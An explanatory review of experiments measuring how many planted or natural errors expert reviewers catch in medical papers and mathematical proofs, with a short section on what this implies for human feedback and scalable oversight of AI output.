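# Can expert human reviewers catch subtle errors in fluent text?

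## What does it mean to catch a planted error?

In expert review, a person with the relevant knowledge reads a document and judges whether it is right. Scientific journals use it to decide which papers to publish. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use it when people compare, correct or approve what an AI system has written. Reviewers miss errors in both settings. To measure how often, researchers deliberately plant errors in a document and count how many the reviewers find.

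In the 1990s, reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received one such document, a manuscript reporting a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial in which an intravenous dose of propranolol, a heart drug, eased the pain of acute migraine. William Baxt and three colleagues had invented the trial and put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript. They reported in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998) that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. In *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?*, Sullivan (2024) presented the study's abstract to an audience of surgeons and still concluded that peer review works but could be better.

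### Why this matters for AI

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of the model's answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Sometimes another AI gives the feedback instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both kinds of feedback as unstable, because human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

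Input from outside evaluators also contributes to Anthropic's decisions about launching models, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model). Anthropic writes in the card that hired workers also help improve its models by choosing between answers and evaluating safety. In biology and chemistry, it lists as one of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses a tendency to make mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch.

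A worker who compares two answers and misses a false statement in one of them will probably pick whichever reads better. If that is the false one, training pushes the model towards more answers like it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this pressure accumulates, so the errors left in a model's work after training on human approval will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not measure this effect, and they apply the argument mainly to tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Still, it is hard to see how training could avoid the effect entirely when its only signal is human approval.

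The volume of AI output is another difficulty for reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the amount of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

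### Subtle errors in fluent text

*Fluent output* is text, written by a person or an AI, whose polish doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A *subtle error* is a false statement, an invalid step or a harmful omission that doesn't disrupt how the text reads and takes knowledge or work to notice. The unsupported conclusion in the migraine paper is a subtle error because readers had to compare it with the results to see the problem.

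In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tried to grade how subtle errors are. They used AI agents to insert errors at three levels of severity into recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, then tested AI reviewers on the altered papers.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator, or a missing normalisation | An equation whose dimensions make no sense |
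| Numbers | Abstract and body differ in the second decimal | Two digits swapped | Percentages that add up to more than 100% |
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value | A method credited to the wrong work | The cited conclusion reversed |
| General | A typo | Methods that do not match the results | An abstract that contradicts the body |

Detection mostly rose as the errors went from subtle to blatant, but these grades mix how hard an error is to see with how serious it is. A wrong sign on a minor term is hard to see but may be harmless, and a typo is just small. An overseer should worry about errors that are both hard to see and serious, like the migraine conclusion.

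Omissions are particularly awkward because there is no false sentence to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers, partly by changing text and partly by deleting it. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their key measure. Another removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, which left open the possibility that they had tried many analyses and published the one that worked. The text reads well without either sentence. Litvak ran the papers through several general-purpose AI models and two commercial review tools. Seven errors were missed by every model and tool, and all seven were omissions.

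### Why experimenters plant errors, and how they count

A *planted error* is an error that someone puts into a text on purpose, so that the experimenters know what there is to find. Without that knowledge, they can't calculate what fraction of the errors a reviewer caught. A reviewer who reports three errors in an ordinary paper may have found every error in it, or only three out of thirty.

Take a paper that holds 10 errors. A reviewer flags 5 passages, and 3 of them are real errors. Two numbers describe the performance:

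- The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that the reviewer reports or corrects: 3 out of 10, or 30%. Many studies call it recall.
- *Precision* is the share of the reported errors that are real: 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The other two flags are *false alarms*, correct statements that the reviewer marked as wrong. (A reviewer who rejects a sound document has also raised a false alarm, at the level of the whole document.)

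Neither number means much alone. If the same paper has 100 passages, 10 of them wrong, a second reviewer who flags all 100 has a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 10%. The author still has to check every passage to find the 10 errors, and so is no better off than before the review. A third reviewer who flags only the most obvious error has a precision of 100% but a detection rate of 10%. A high detection rate is therefore impressive only if the reviewer flagged few correct passages.

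In Litvak's test, the systems that commented more tended to catch more planted errors. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the 10 papers and caught 66 of the 100 errors, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. A comment that matches no planted error may still be correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own, so dividing 66 by 704 doesn't give GPT-5.5's precision. Litvak acknowledges this: "Recall is now measurable; precision is not." Planting errors gives the experimenter a list of some of the errors in a text, and that list is close to complete only if the text was written from scratch.

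Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by also giving each AI reviewer a copy of every paper without planted errors. They could not treat every complaint about these copies as a false alarm, because real papers contain mistakes, so they used a panel of AI models, mathematical software and code to sort the complaints into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. This takes a lot of extra work, but researchers who skip it can report a detection rate and can say little about how many false alarms came with it.

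### Noticing, reporting and reaching the right verdict

"Catching" an error can mean noticing it while reading, reporting it in writing to someone who can act on it, or reaching the right verdict on the whole document, such as rejecting a paper that does not deserve to be published. Studies often do not distinguish between these, although a reviewer can easily do one without another.

Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), described how the journal put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. One of the reviewers, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, responded in a letter to *Times Higher Education* in June 2015. Greenhalgh recalled that the review's covering letter called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Counting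 reported errors would give Greenhalgh at most three out of eight, even though the verdict was correct. Nobody knows how many of the errors Greenhalgh noticed, or would have noticed after reading on. Greenhalgh suspected that many other reviewers also dismissed the paper in a quick paragraph and went back to their jobs.

That is one person's recollection, but the migraine study is consistent with it. Of the 199 reviewers who gave a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the manuscript, 67 wanted a revision and 15 wanted to accept it. On average, those who rejected it identified 39% of the major errors, those who asked for a revision 30%, and those who accepted it 17%. So even the reviewers who reached the right verdict did not report most of the major errors.

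If 68% of the reviewers missed the gap between results and conclusions, only about 65 noticed it, yet 117 recommended rejection. At least 50 reviewers must therefore have recommended rejecting the paper for other reasons, without mentioning what was arguably its worst fault. A study that recorded only verdicts would have counted these reviewers as successes because they were right about the paper, even though they missed the error.

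(Baxt's team wrote that reviewers "did not realize" the problem. What they had in hand was the returned reviews, so strictly speaking they knew what reviewers had reported. Some may have realised it and thought one fatal flaw was enough.)

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a study at the BMJ, likewise found that reviewers who did not reject a paper had detected fewer of its errors. The obvious explanation is that people who see more errors are more inclined to reject, but reviewers who dislike a paper may also look harder for reasons to reject it. Greenhalgh's case suggests a third effect that works against both, in which reviewers who decide early to reject a paper stop listing its errors. Published detection rates don't separate these effects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes the controlled trials as showing that reviewers detect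 between a quarter and a third of inserted errors. That figure is best read as the share of errors reviewers reported, which probably understates the share they noticed.

A high rate of correct verdicts also needs careful interpretation. Every reviewer in the migraine study received the same flawed manuscript, so someone who rejects every paper would have appeared to judge well. A study can distinguish good judgement from severity only if its reviewers receive both sound and unsound documents.

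Which of the three outcomes matters depends on how the review will be used. A worker who chooses between two AI answers passes on only the choice, so a flaw that the worker noticed but thought too minor to change it has no effect on training. Someone who reviews AI-written code or a safety analysis needs to report the specific error, because whoever has to fix it may not otherwise know about it.

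### The limits of planted errors

Litvak distinguishes two ways planted errors may differ from natural ones. The individual errors may be unlike those that authors make, and the mix may be wrong, with too many errors of a rare kind and too few of a common one. Nobody knows the true mix, since finding out would require a method that catches every error.

The experimenter also sets the difficulty, deliberately or not. Litvak's first batch of errors was so basic that the AI models found nearly all of them, and it took several rounds to produce a harder set. The best system's later result, 71 of 100 caught, therefore depends partly on the system and partly on how hard Litvak tried. Every detection rate for human reviewers on planted errors also depends partly on the experimenter's effort.

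It isn't clear whether studies that use planted errors overstate or understate how well reviewers catch natural ones. A natural error in a submitted paper has already got past its author, and often the author's colleagues, which would make it harder to catch than a freshly planted one. But experimenters often try to make their errors subtle, whereas real authors also make plenty of careless mistakes that any attentive reader would see. The first consideration seems stronger for output from AI trained on human approval, if Bowkis and colleagues are right about which errors survive.

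The second limit is that a test document may contain more errors than real documents do. The migraine manuscript had 23. Schroter and colleagues put 14 into each of their papers, and Litvak put in 10. Zubeldia and colleagues used only about four per copy because they thought this was more typical of real papers. As a rough comparison, *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published machine-learning papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. That average is affected by the checker's misses and false alarms and comes from a different field than the medical studies, but it suggests that 23 is high.

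Planting many errors in one text can lower or raise the detection rate. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws may stop, as Greenhalgh did, and leave the rest uncounted. Or the first few errors may make the reviewer read the rest more suspiciously than they would read a mostly sound text.

The effect on precision is easier to work out. It depends on the *base rate*, which is how common errors are in the material before anyone checks it. The reviewer in the earlier example found 3 of 10 errors in a paper of 100 passages and raised 2 false alarms on the 90 correct ones, so precision was 60%. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, checks a 100-passage paper with only one error. The reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it, which is 0.3 errors found on average, and raises 2.2 false alarms on the 99 correct passages. Precision falls to 0.3 out of 2.5, or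 12%, though the reviewer is no less skilled. A precision figure from a test document with many errors will therefore be far too high for ordinary work, where serious errors are rarer.

### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI criticise the first. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Researchers usually test these protocols with a method from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which builds on a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts, who only check at the end how well the non-experts did.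 Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, and in their own first experiment they replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answer keys. For work with no answer key, such as a long proof or a research report, the test is only as good as the experts' ability to find errors in the work.

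## What happened when medical journals planted errors in papers?

Medical editors began planting errors in papers because they doubted the quality of the reviews they relied on and had no good way to measure it. Sending the same flawed paper to hundreds of reviewers also let them compare one reviewer with another.

Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson ran an early Scandinavian experiment of this kind, *Multiple blinded reviews of the same two manuscripts* (1994). They compared how different reviewers dealt with the same two papers and examined whether the reviewer's characteristics or the language of the paper made a difference. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues cite it in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), along with three later experiments, as evidence that reviewers have trouble spotting problems that an experimenter has inserted. In the later experiments, two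 at the BMJ and one at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the researchers counted the errors that reviewers reported.

### Two errors out of eight

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had accepted but not yet printed, introduced eight weaknesses into its methods, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. Just over half, 221, returned a report. On average, they commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

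Individual reviewers differed a lot. Martyn (2011), one of the two colleagues, retold the experiment in *Peer review* as an imaginary conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. In this account, a few reviewers commented on four or five errors, more commented on one or two, and quite a lot found none. A few reviewers wrote angry letters when the journal told them what it had done. The editor says reviewing takes at least a couple of hours and requires a background in trial design and data analysis as well as knowledge of the subject, but admits that hardly anyone gets trained for it.

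Godlee's team had planted the errors to find out whether anonymity affects the quality of reviews. The team varied whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected the average number of weaknesses reviewers reported, which ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 across the groups. Hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although the confidence interval extends to no effect.

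One of the five groups didn't know it was in a study. Its members received the paper in the journal's usual way, and they did no better or worse than the others. This is some evidence that reviewers behave in these experiments roughly as they do in ordinary work, but it isn't strong, because the 221 reports averaged only about 44 per group, too few to reveal a small difference.

### The migraine manuscript

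At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Baxt's team sent their invented propranolol trial to 262 reviewers and received 203 reviews, a much higher response rate than the BMJ's. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39.1% of the 10 major errors, the 67 who wanted a revision found 29.6%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper found 17.3%. Weighting these figures by group size gives an overall detection rate of about 34%, or three to four major errors per reviewer.

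Thirty-two percent of the reviewers identified the gap between the results and the conclusions, slightly below the average for major errors, even though this gap undermines the whole paper.

### Three papers with nine major errors each

The largest of the experiments also used BMJ reviewers. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers to three groups, two of which would receive training, and sent them all the same three papers, one at a time. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors.

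Schroter, Black and colleagues explained how they had made the papers in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, changed the titles, removed the authors' names and added the errors. All three trials were about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any branch of medicine would know enough to judge them. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. They had three weeks for each paper, received the BMJ's standard guidance and worked without pay. Two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in counted the errors each reviewer had found, and their counts agreed closely.

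On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals, adds that each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who on average found only about one of the five minor errors. The standard deviation for major errors in the first paper was 1.9, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found about half of the major errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it found at most one.

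| Experiment | Reviews | Major errors planted | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | 221 | 8 (not graded) | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These rates are surprisingly close for experiments that used different papers, errors and journals. They may slightly overstate how well reviewers do, because they cover only people who agreed to take part and then completed their reviews. Only 48% of the reviewers Schroter's team considered were eligible and agreed to join. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, against 2.67 for those who continued. This loss of weaker reviewers is enough to explain most of the rise in errors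 found between the first paper and the second.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a sound trial, chance alone decides who receives which treatment. If something else influences the choice, the groups may differ from the start, and a difference in outcomes may not be due to the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

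Reviewers were least likely to catch errors concerning the context of the study, and Schroter and colleagues single these out when they warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors. One plausible reason for the difference is that reviewers learn to check randomisation in every trial they read, but papers have no standard place to check whether the study makes sense in its context.

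### What training changed, and for how long

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training and another received a package of exercises to work through alone. Both covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial critically. A third group received no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

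| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Training day | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Training thus helped reviewers catch up to one more of the nine major errors in the second paper. By the third paper the advantage had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each group had done at the start.

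The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so there was no obvious sign that they had forgotten their training. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. They may have benefited from practice, since they had already reviewed two badly flawed papers for the study. The errors in the third paper may also have been easier to find. In that case, the trained reviewers should have improved just as much, and their smaller gain would suggest that some of the training had worn off. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

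Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained ones. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right decision for papers this poor. But the reviewers never received a sound paper, so the higher rejection rates could mean that training improved their judgment or only that it made them harsher.

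Reviewers expected the training to help more than it did. In both trained groups, about four in five of those who answered the question thought their reviews would improve. Two editors rated the reviews of the second paper on a five-point scale. The self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, and the training-day group scored 0.16 points higher. The time reviewers spent did not differ greatly between groups. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed 10 studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

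### Did the reviewers just stop listing errors?

All these rates count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and some reviewers may have stopped writing once they had found enough to justify rejection, as Greenhalgh's letter describes for the eight-error BMJ paper. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have done the same. This is especially relevant to their experiment because a clear majority of the reviewers recommended rejection.

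However, early stopping was probably not the main cause of the low counts, because the reviewers who did not reject a paper listed fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers who ask for a revision have good reason to list more, since the authors can only fix the faults they hear about. In the migraine study, the 82 reviewers who wanted to revise or accept the paper reported 27% of the major errors on average. At the BMJ, most of the reviewers who did not reject a paper failed to mention even the biased randomisation, the easiest of its major errors to catch.

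The training results support the same conclusion. The self-taught reviewers were more likely than the untrained ones to reject the second paper, so more of them had a reason to stop early, but they still listed one more major error on average.

Reviewers who stopped early may still have noticed many more errors than they reported. If each of the 117 reviewers who rejected the migraine paper had noticed twice as many major errors as they reported, the average share of major errors noticed by all the reviewers would rise from 34% to 57%. Nobody knows whether doubling is too much or too little.

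The 27% figure is harder to explain away, but it probably understates what a typical reviewer notices. It comes from reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and people who see fewer errors are less inclined to reject. These reviewers still matter most to an editor, because their recommendations would have kept the paper under consideration.

Greenhalgh's letter also complains more broadly that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when it is really a matter of interpretation and judgement. On this view, artificial experiments strip reviewing of its social context and build in their designers' assumptions. This is a fair criticism of counting the errors reviewers spot, but their verdicts were not very good either. Although the papers had nine or 10 major errors each, 41% of the reviewers who gave a recommendation in the migraine study did not recommend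 rejection. For the first BMJ paper, the figure was 30% among reviewers who went on with the study and 42% among those who dropped out.

### The same errors with a different result

Reviewers who reject a paper report more of its errors, perhaps partly because they disliked it from the start and looked harder. To test this, an experimenter has to change how much reviewers like a paper without changing its errors.

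In a randomised trial in 2010, Emerson, Warme and colleagues planted errors in papers they sent to reviewers from *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* and *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* reports that 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in the main finding, which was positive in one and showed no difference between the treatments in the other.

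Reviewers of the positive version reported an average of 0.41 errors, while reviewers of the no-difference version reported 0.85. Reviewers of the positive version were also more likely to recommend publication, and they gave the methods higher scores even though the methods sections were identical.

Both averages are low in absolute terms. Reviewers of the positive version reported an average of 0.41 errors each, so at least 59% of them must have reported none, since everyone else reported at least one. By the same reasoning, at least 15% of the reviewers of the no-difference version reported none.

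The reviewers' attitude to the result therefore affected how many errors they reported. Perhaps they read a disappointing result more suspiciously, or perhaps they noticed the same errors in both versions but only reported them when they wanted to justify a negative recommendation. A count of reported errors can't distinguish these explanations. In the migraine study, rejecting reviewers probably reported more errors than accepting reviewers partly because people who disliked the paper looked harder or complained more, and not only because sharper reviewers rejected it.

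The result also suggests that a reviewer's detection rate depends on more than skill. The orthopaedic reviewers had the same expertise and were given the same errors whichever version they received, but those who read the version with the more welcome conclusion reported half as many errors.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors could make reviewers look worse than they are if experimenters make the errors unnaturally hard to see. Cole and colleagues, heart researchers at Imperial College London, instead tested readers on errors already in a published article, a 2010 report of the STAR-heart study. The study compared 191 patients who received a stem-cell treatment for chronic heart failure with 200 who did not.

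The researchers chose the article because it contained many discrepancies, defined as two or more statements or results that cannot all be true. It had also passed peer review, attracted public criticism, and then survived an editorial re-evaluation and a further statistical review. Some of its discrepancies were arithmetical. One table recorded a change in oxygen consumption from 1546 to 1539 millilitres per minute as a fall of 29.3, when the fall was 7. Another reported 18.1% for the group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group. The records also showed patients returning for check-ups after they had died or dropped out of contact.

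The team approached 343 people in seven countries, mostly at conferences and academic workplaces, and 260 agreed to take part. The team asked each participant to look for discrepancies in the article's tables and figures. The team already knew of 37, and participants found two more that the team had missed despite prolonged analysis, for a total of 39.

The 260 readers could each have noticed 39 discrepancies, but together they made 474 of the 10,140 possible detections, a rate of 4.7%. Most readers (62%) found none, while one found 26. Readers most often noticed that the two groups of patients differed significantly at the start of the study in how much blood the heart pumped out with each beat, but 82% missed even this. No reader noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale with no negative values.

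The scoring was generous, too. A reader who pointed out several discrepancies of the same type in a table got credit for all of that type in the table. The team also left out a group of misleading omissions, in which the article had not marked statistically significant changes as significant, because the journal's own reviewers pointed out that these didn't fit the definition the readers had received.

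The 4.7% rate is far lower than the 25% to 34% in the planted-error experiments, but the two are not directly comparable. Half of Cole's readers were medical students. The median reader who recorded a time spent 20 minutes on the article, much less than the couple of hours that Martyn's editor considers the minimum for a review. The fairest comparison is with the readers who had published research and took at least the median time. They found 11.5% of the discrepancies, still less than half the lowest rate for planted errors.

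The errors also differed. A reader who knows what a good trial looks like can notice biased randomisation in the methods section, but has to do the sum to find the wrong subtraction in a table. These discrepancies had already got past everyone who checked the article before publication, so they were probably harder to see than the average error in a newly submitted paper.

Many readers did not really do the sums. Many later told the researchers that they had been looking for possible conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients. Only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the article's first two tables, which the researchers had asked them to do. Readers seem to slip easily back into reading a paper for its findings, even after being told to check it.

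The experiment doesn't support the suspicion that reviewers do badly only because experimenters plant unusually difficult errors. Greenhalgh's objection doesn't apply here either, because nobody had to give a verdict on the article before looking for its errors, so nobody could stop after finding enough to reject it. The experiment can't establish that natural errors are harder to catch in general, because it used only one article, which the researchers had picked for its many faults.

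Readers who spent more time or had published more papers tended to find more discrepancies, but both relationships were weak. The correlation with discrepancies found was 0.22 for time spent and 0.13 for papers published, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

The researchers gave each participant a copy of the tables and figures with the discrepancies marked, and asked whether the article's conclusion was correct. Of those who answered, 49% said it was incorrect, 22% said it was correct, and the rest were undecided. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discrepancies may have innocent explanations. For example, a percentage can look impossible because the article's authors forgot to say that data were missing for some patients.

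Other researchers later pooled the STAR-heart results with those of many other trials in a meta-analysis and concluded that treatment with bone marrow cells improves survival. They had assessed the quality of the studies they included, but Cole's team found no sign in that assessment that the researchers had noticed any of the discrepancies.

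## How many errors get past referees in mathematics?

A mathematical proof derives a theorem from facts that mathematicians already accept, and the argument is on the page. An expert with enough time can therefore, in principle, check it by reading alone, whereas someone who reviews a clinical trial can't examine the patients and has to take the data on trust. If expert reading catches subtle errors reliably anywhere, it should do so in mathematics.

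Published proofs leave a lot out. Authors skip routine steps on purpose because a proof with every step written down would be too long for readers to take in, as Greiffenhagen explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024). Readers have to supply the missing steps. A phrase like "it is easy to see that" reads equally well whether the skipped step works or fails, so a fluent proof can contain a fatal error.

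### What referees do

Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, 87 of them editors, about how mathematics journals check papers, and collected 100 technical reports by referees, the experts who do the checking. The interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, compared with two to six hours in other disciplines. Some remembered spending 50 hours on one paper, or six weeks doing nothing else. Because checking takes so much work, most editors ask for only one report.

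Referees seldom read a paper line by line. They look for the structure of the argument and then go to where they expect the difficulty to be. One interviewee, faced with a 70-page paper on a familiar problem, opens it at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods, and skip what looks plausible. One admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believing the second.

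Referees can find errors by checking the places where experts expect them, but the author is usually an expert too and has probably worked hardest on those same places. The errors left in a submitted paper are therefore more likely to be in the parts that everyone finds plausible.

Referees usually know who wrote the paper, and they check authors with a good record less strictly. One editor thought the process would break down if referees checked every paper as closely as a new PhD's. But referees look harder when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area, and some authors have a reputation for sloppy work.

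Greiffenhagen also summarises two earlier surveys. In 2010, Geist and colleagues asked 13 editors what they expected of referees, and only half expected them to check every detail of a proof. About half thought referees did these checks well. In 2014, Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians about their own refereeing and found that some check every detail while others trust certain authors. An editor who receives a favourable report may therefore not know how much of the proof the referee checked.

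Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. Far more often they report a gap, meaning a step they can't follow, and they may not know whether the proof is at fault or they have misunderstood it. One referee who objected to a step in a proof in the first round wrote in the second that it now seemed straightforward, and wondered why it had ever seemed wrong.

Referees can catch errors by asking the author to explain gaps in a proof. When Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, two referees spent a summer on it and emailed him questions every day. Wiles answered them easily until one, from the referee Nick Katz, exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the problem earlier, when he sat through a lecture course in which Wiles presented the proof, but as a referee he demanded an explanation of every step that wasn't clear.

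### Counting errors in published papers

The best-known estimate comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) uses 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, a publication that describes papers after they have appeared in journals. Bergman read the papers unusually carefully. Lamport counted the reviews that reported a serious error, defined as an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the paper's author had believed to be correct.

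Lamport counted 28 such reviews, exactly a third of the total. In 11 of them, or 13% of all the papers, a stated result was false. In the other 17, Bergman had found something wrong with a proof but had not shown that the result was false. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologised for saying in several talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when the evidence was about incorrect proofs or theorems.

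This is thin evidence, as Lamport acknowledges. The papers were all in Bergman's own area and weren't chosen at random. Even a random sample of 84 papers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Whether a mistake counts as serious or as a slip depends on what the author believed, which Lamport had to guess. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from having counted 17 errors both times. But one review was borderline the second time, and Lamport counted it as no error so that the totals would match.

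The count could also be too low, because Bergman may have missed errors. If Bergman caught 80% of the papers with serious errors, the true share was 42%.

Other counts are even harder to interpret. Joseph Grcar's *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013) measured how often journals publish corrections, but Grcar says few errors are reported that way. In 1935, Maurice Lecat listed 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. The list shows that errors were not confined to a few careless people, but we can't calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many papers the errors were drawn from. A former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once said, partly in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed.

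Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an AI checker over tens of thousands of mathematics papers on a preprint server and reported error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in the history of mathematics. These figures deserve little weight because the AI's verdicts were the only measure of error, and the paper gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. Rivin highlights seven papers by Leonhard Euler that the checker flagged, but for four of them the checker also judged its own proof to be wrong.

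### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. Kempe's idea was to remove one region, colour the smaller map that remains, and then put the region back:

1. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Remove it and colour the rest with four colours.
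2. If its neighbours use only three colours, give the region the fourth.
3. Suppose instead that it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Start from the red neighbour and follow every path that runs only through red and green regions. If no path reaches the green neighbour, swap red and green along all of them. The red neighbour turns green, so red is free for the missing region. If a path does reach the green neighbour, it closes a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on one side of the ring then frees blue.
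4. Suppose it has five neighbours, two of them blue. In the hardest case, two rings exist. Behind one ring, a swap of blue and yellow removes blue from one neighbour. Behind the other, a swap of blue and green removes it from the second. Do both, and blue is free.

Each swap in the last step is sound by itself. But the two rings can cross, and then the first swap can recolour part of the ring that was supposed to contain the second swap. The second swap spreads through the break to the green neighbour and turns it blue, so blue is still not free. In 1890, eleven years after the proof appeared, Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails.

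Readers had failed to check whether two moves, each valid alone, are still valid together. At least one of them, William Story, an editor at the journal, had read the proof closely. He published a note directly after Kempe's paper that fixed minor omissions in its handling of special cases, but he missed the flaw that invalidated the proof.

Errors still get past referees, and a reviewer who finds a real and subtle one may miss a more important one. A reader sent a mathematician who posts online as theHigherGeometer (2026) a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's published papers. The main theorem of that part of the paper didn't need the lemma. But the paper also misdescribed a definition on which all the later statements depended, and both the reader and the journal's referee had missed that.

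### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov in 1990. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*, Carlos Simpson published a paper in 1998 indicating that the result might be wrong. Voevodsky went through the details for years and remained convinced that it was right until the autumn of 2013, when he confirmed that the main theorem was false. The theorem failed in the simple case, which neither author had bothered to check, although the proof worked in all the difficult ones.

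The error lasted 23 years, and for the last 15 of them a published paper disputed the theorem. Voevodsky explained why in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't point to the step in the original proof that failed, so it wasn't clear which of the two papers was wrong. By then, Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations. Other mathematicians quietly stopped using the theorem, but nobody pressed Voevodsky or Kapranov about it.

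Voevodsky's other error was in a key lemma of a paper that mathematicians studied in seminars and used in their own work for years without noticing the mistake. It came to light when Voevodsky gave a series of lectures on the material and Pierre Deligne took notes, checking every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but a weaker one was enough for everything that depended on it.

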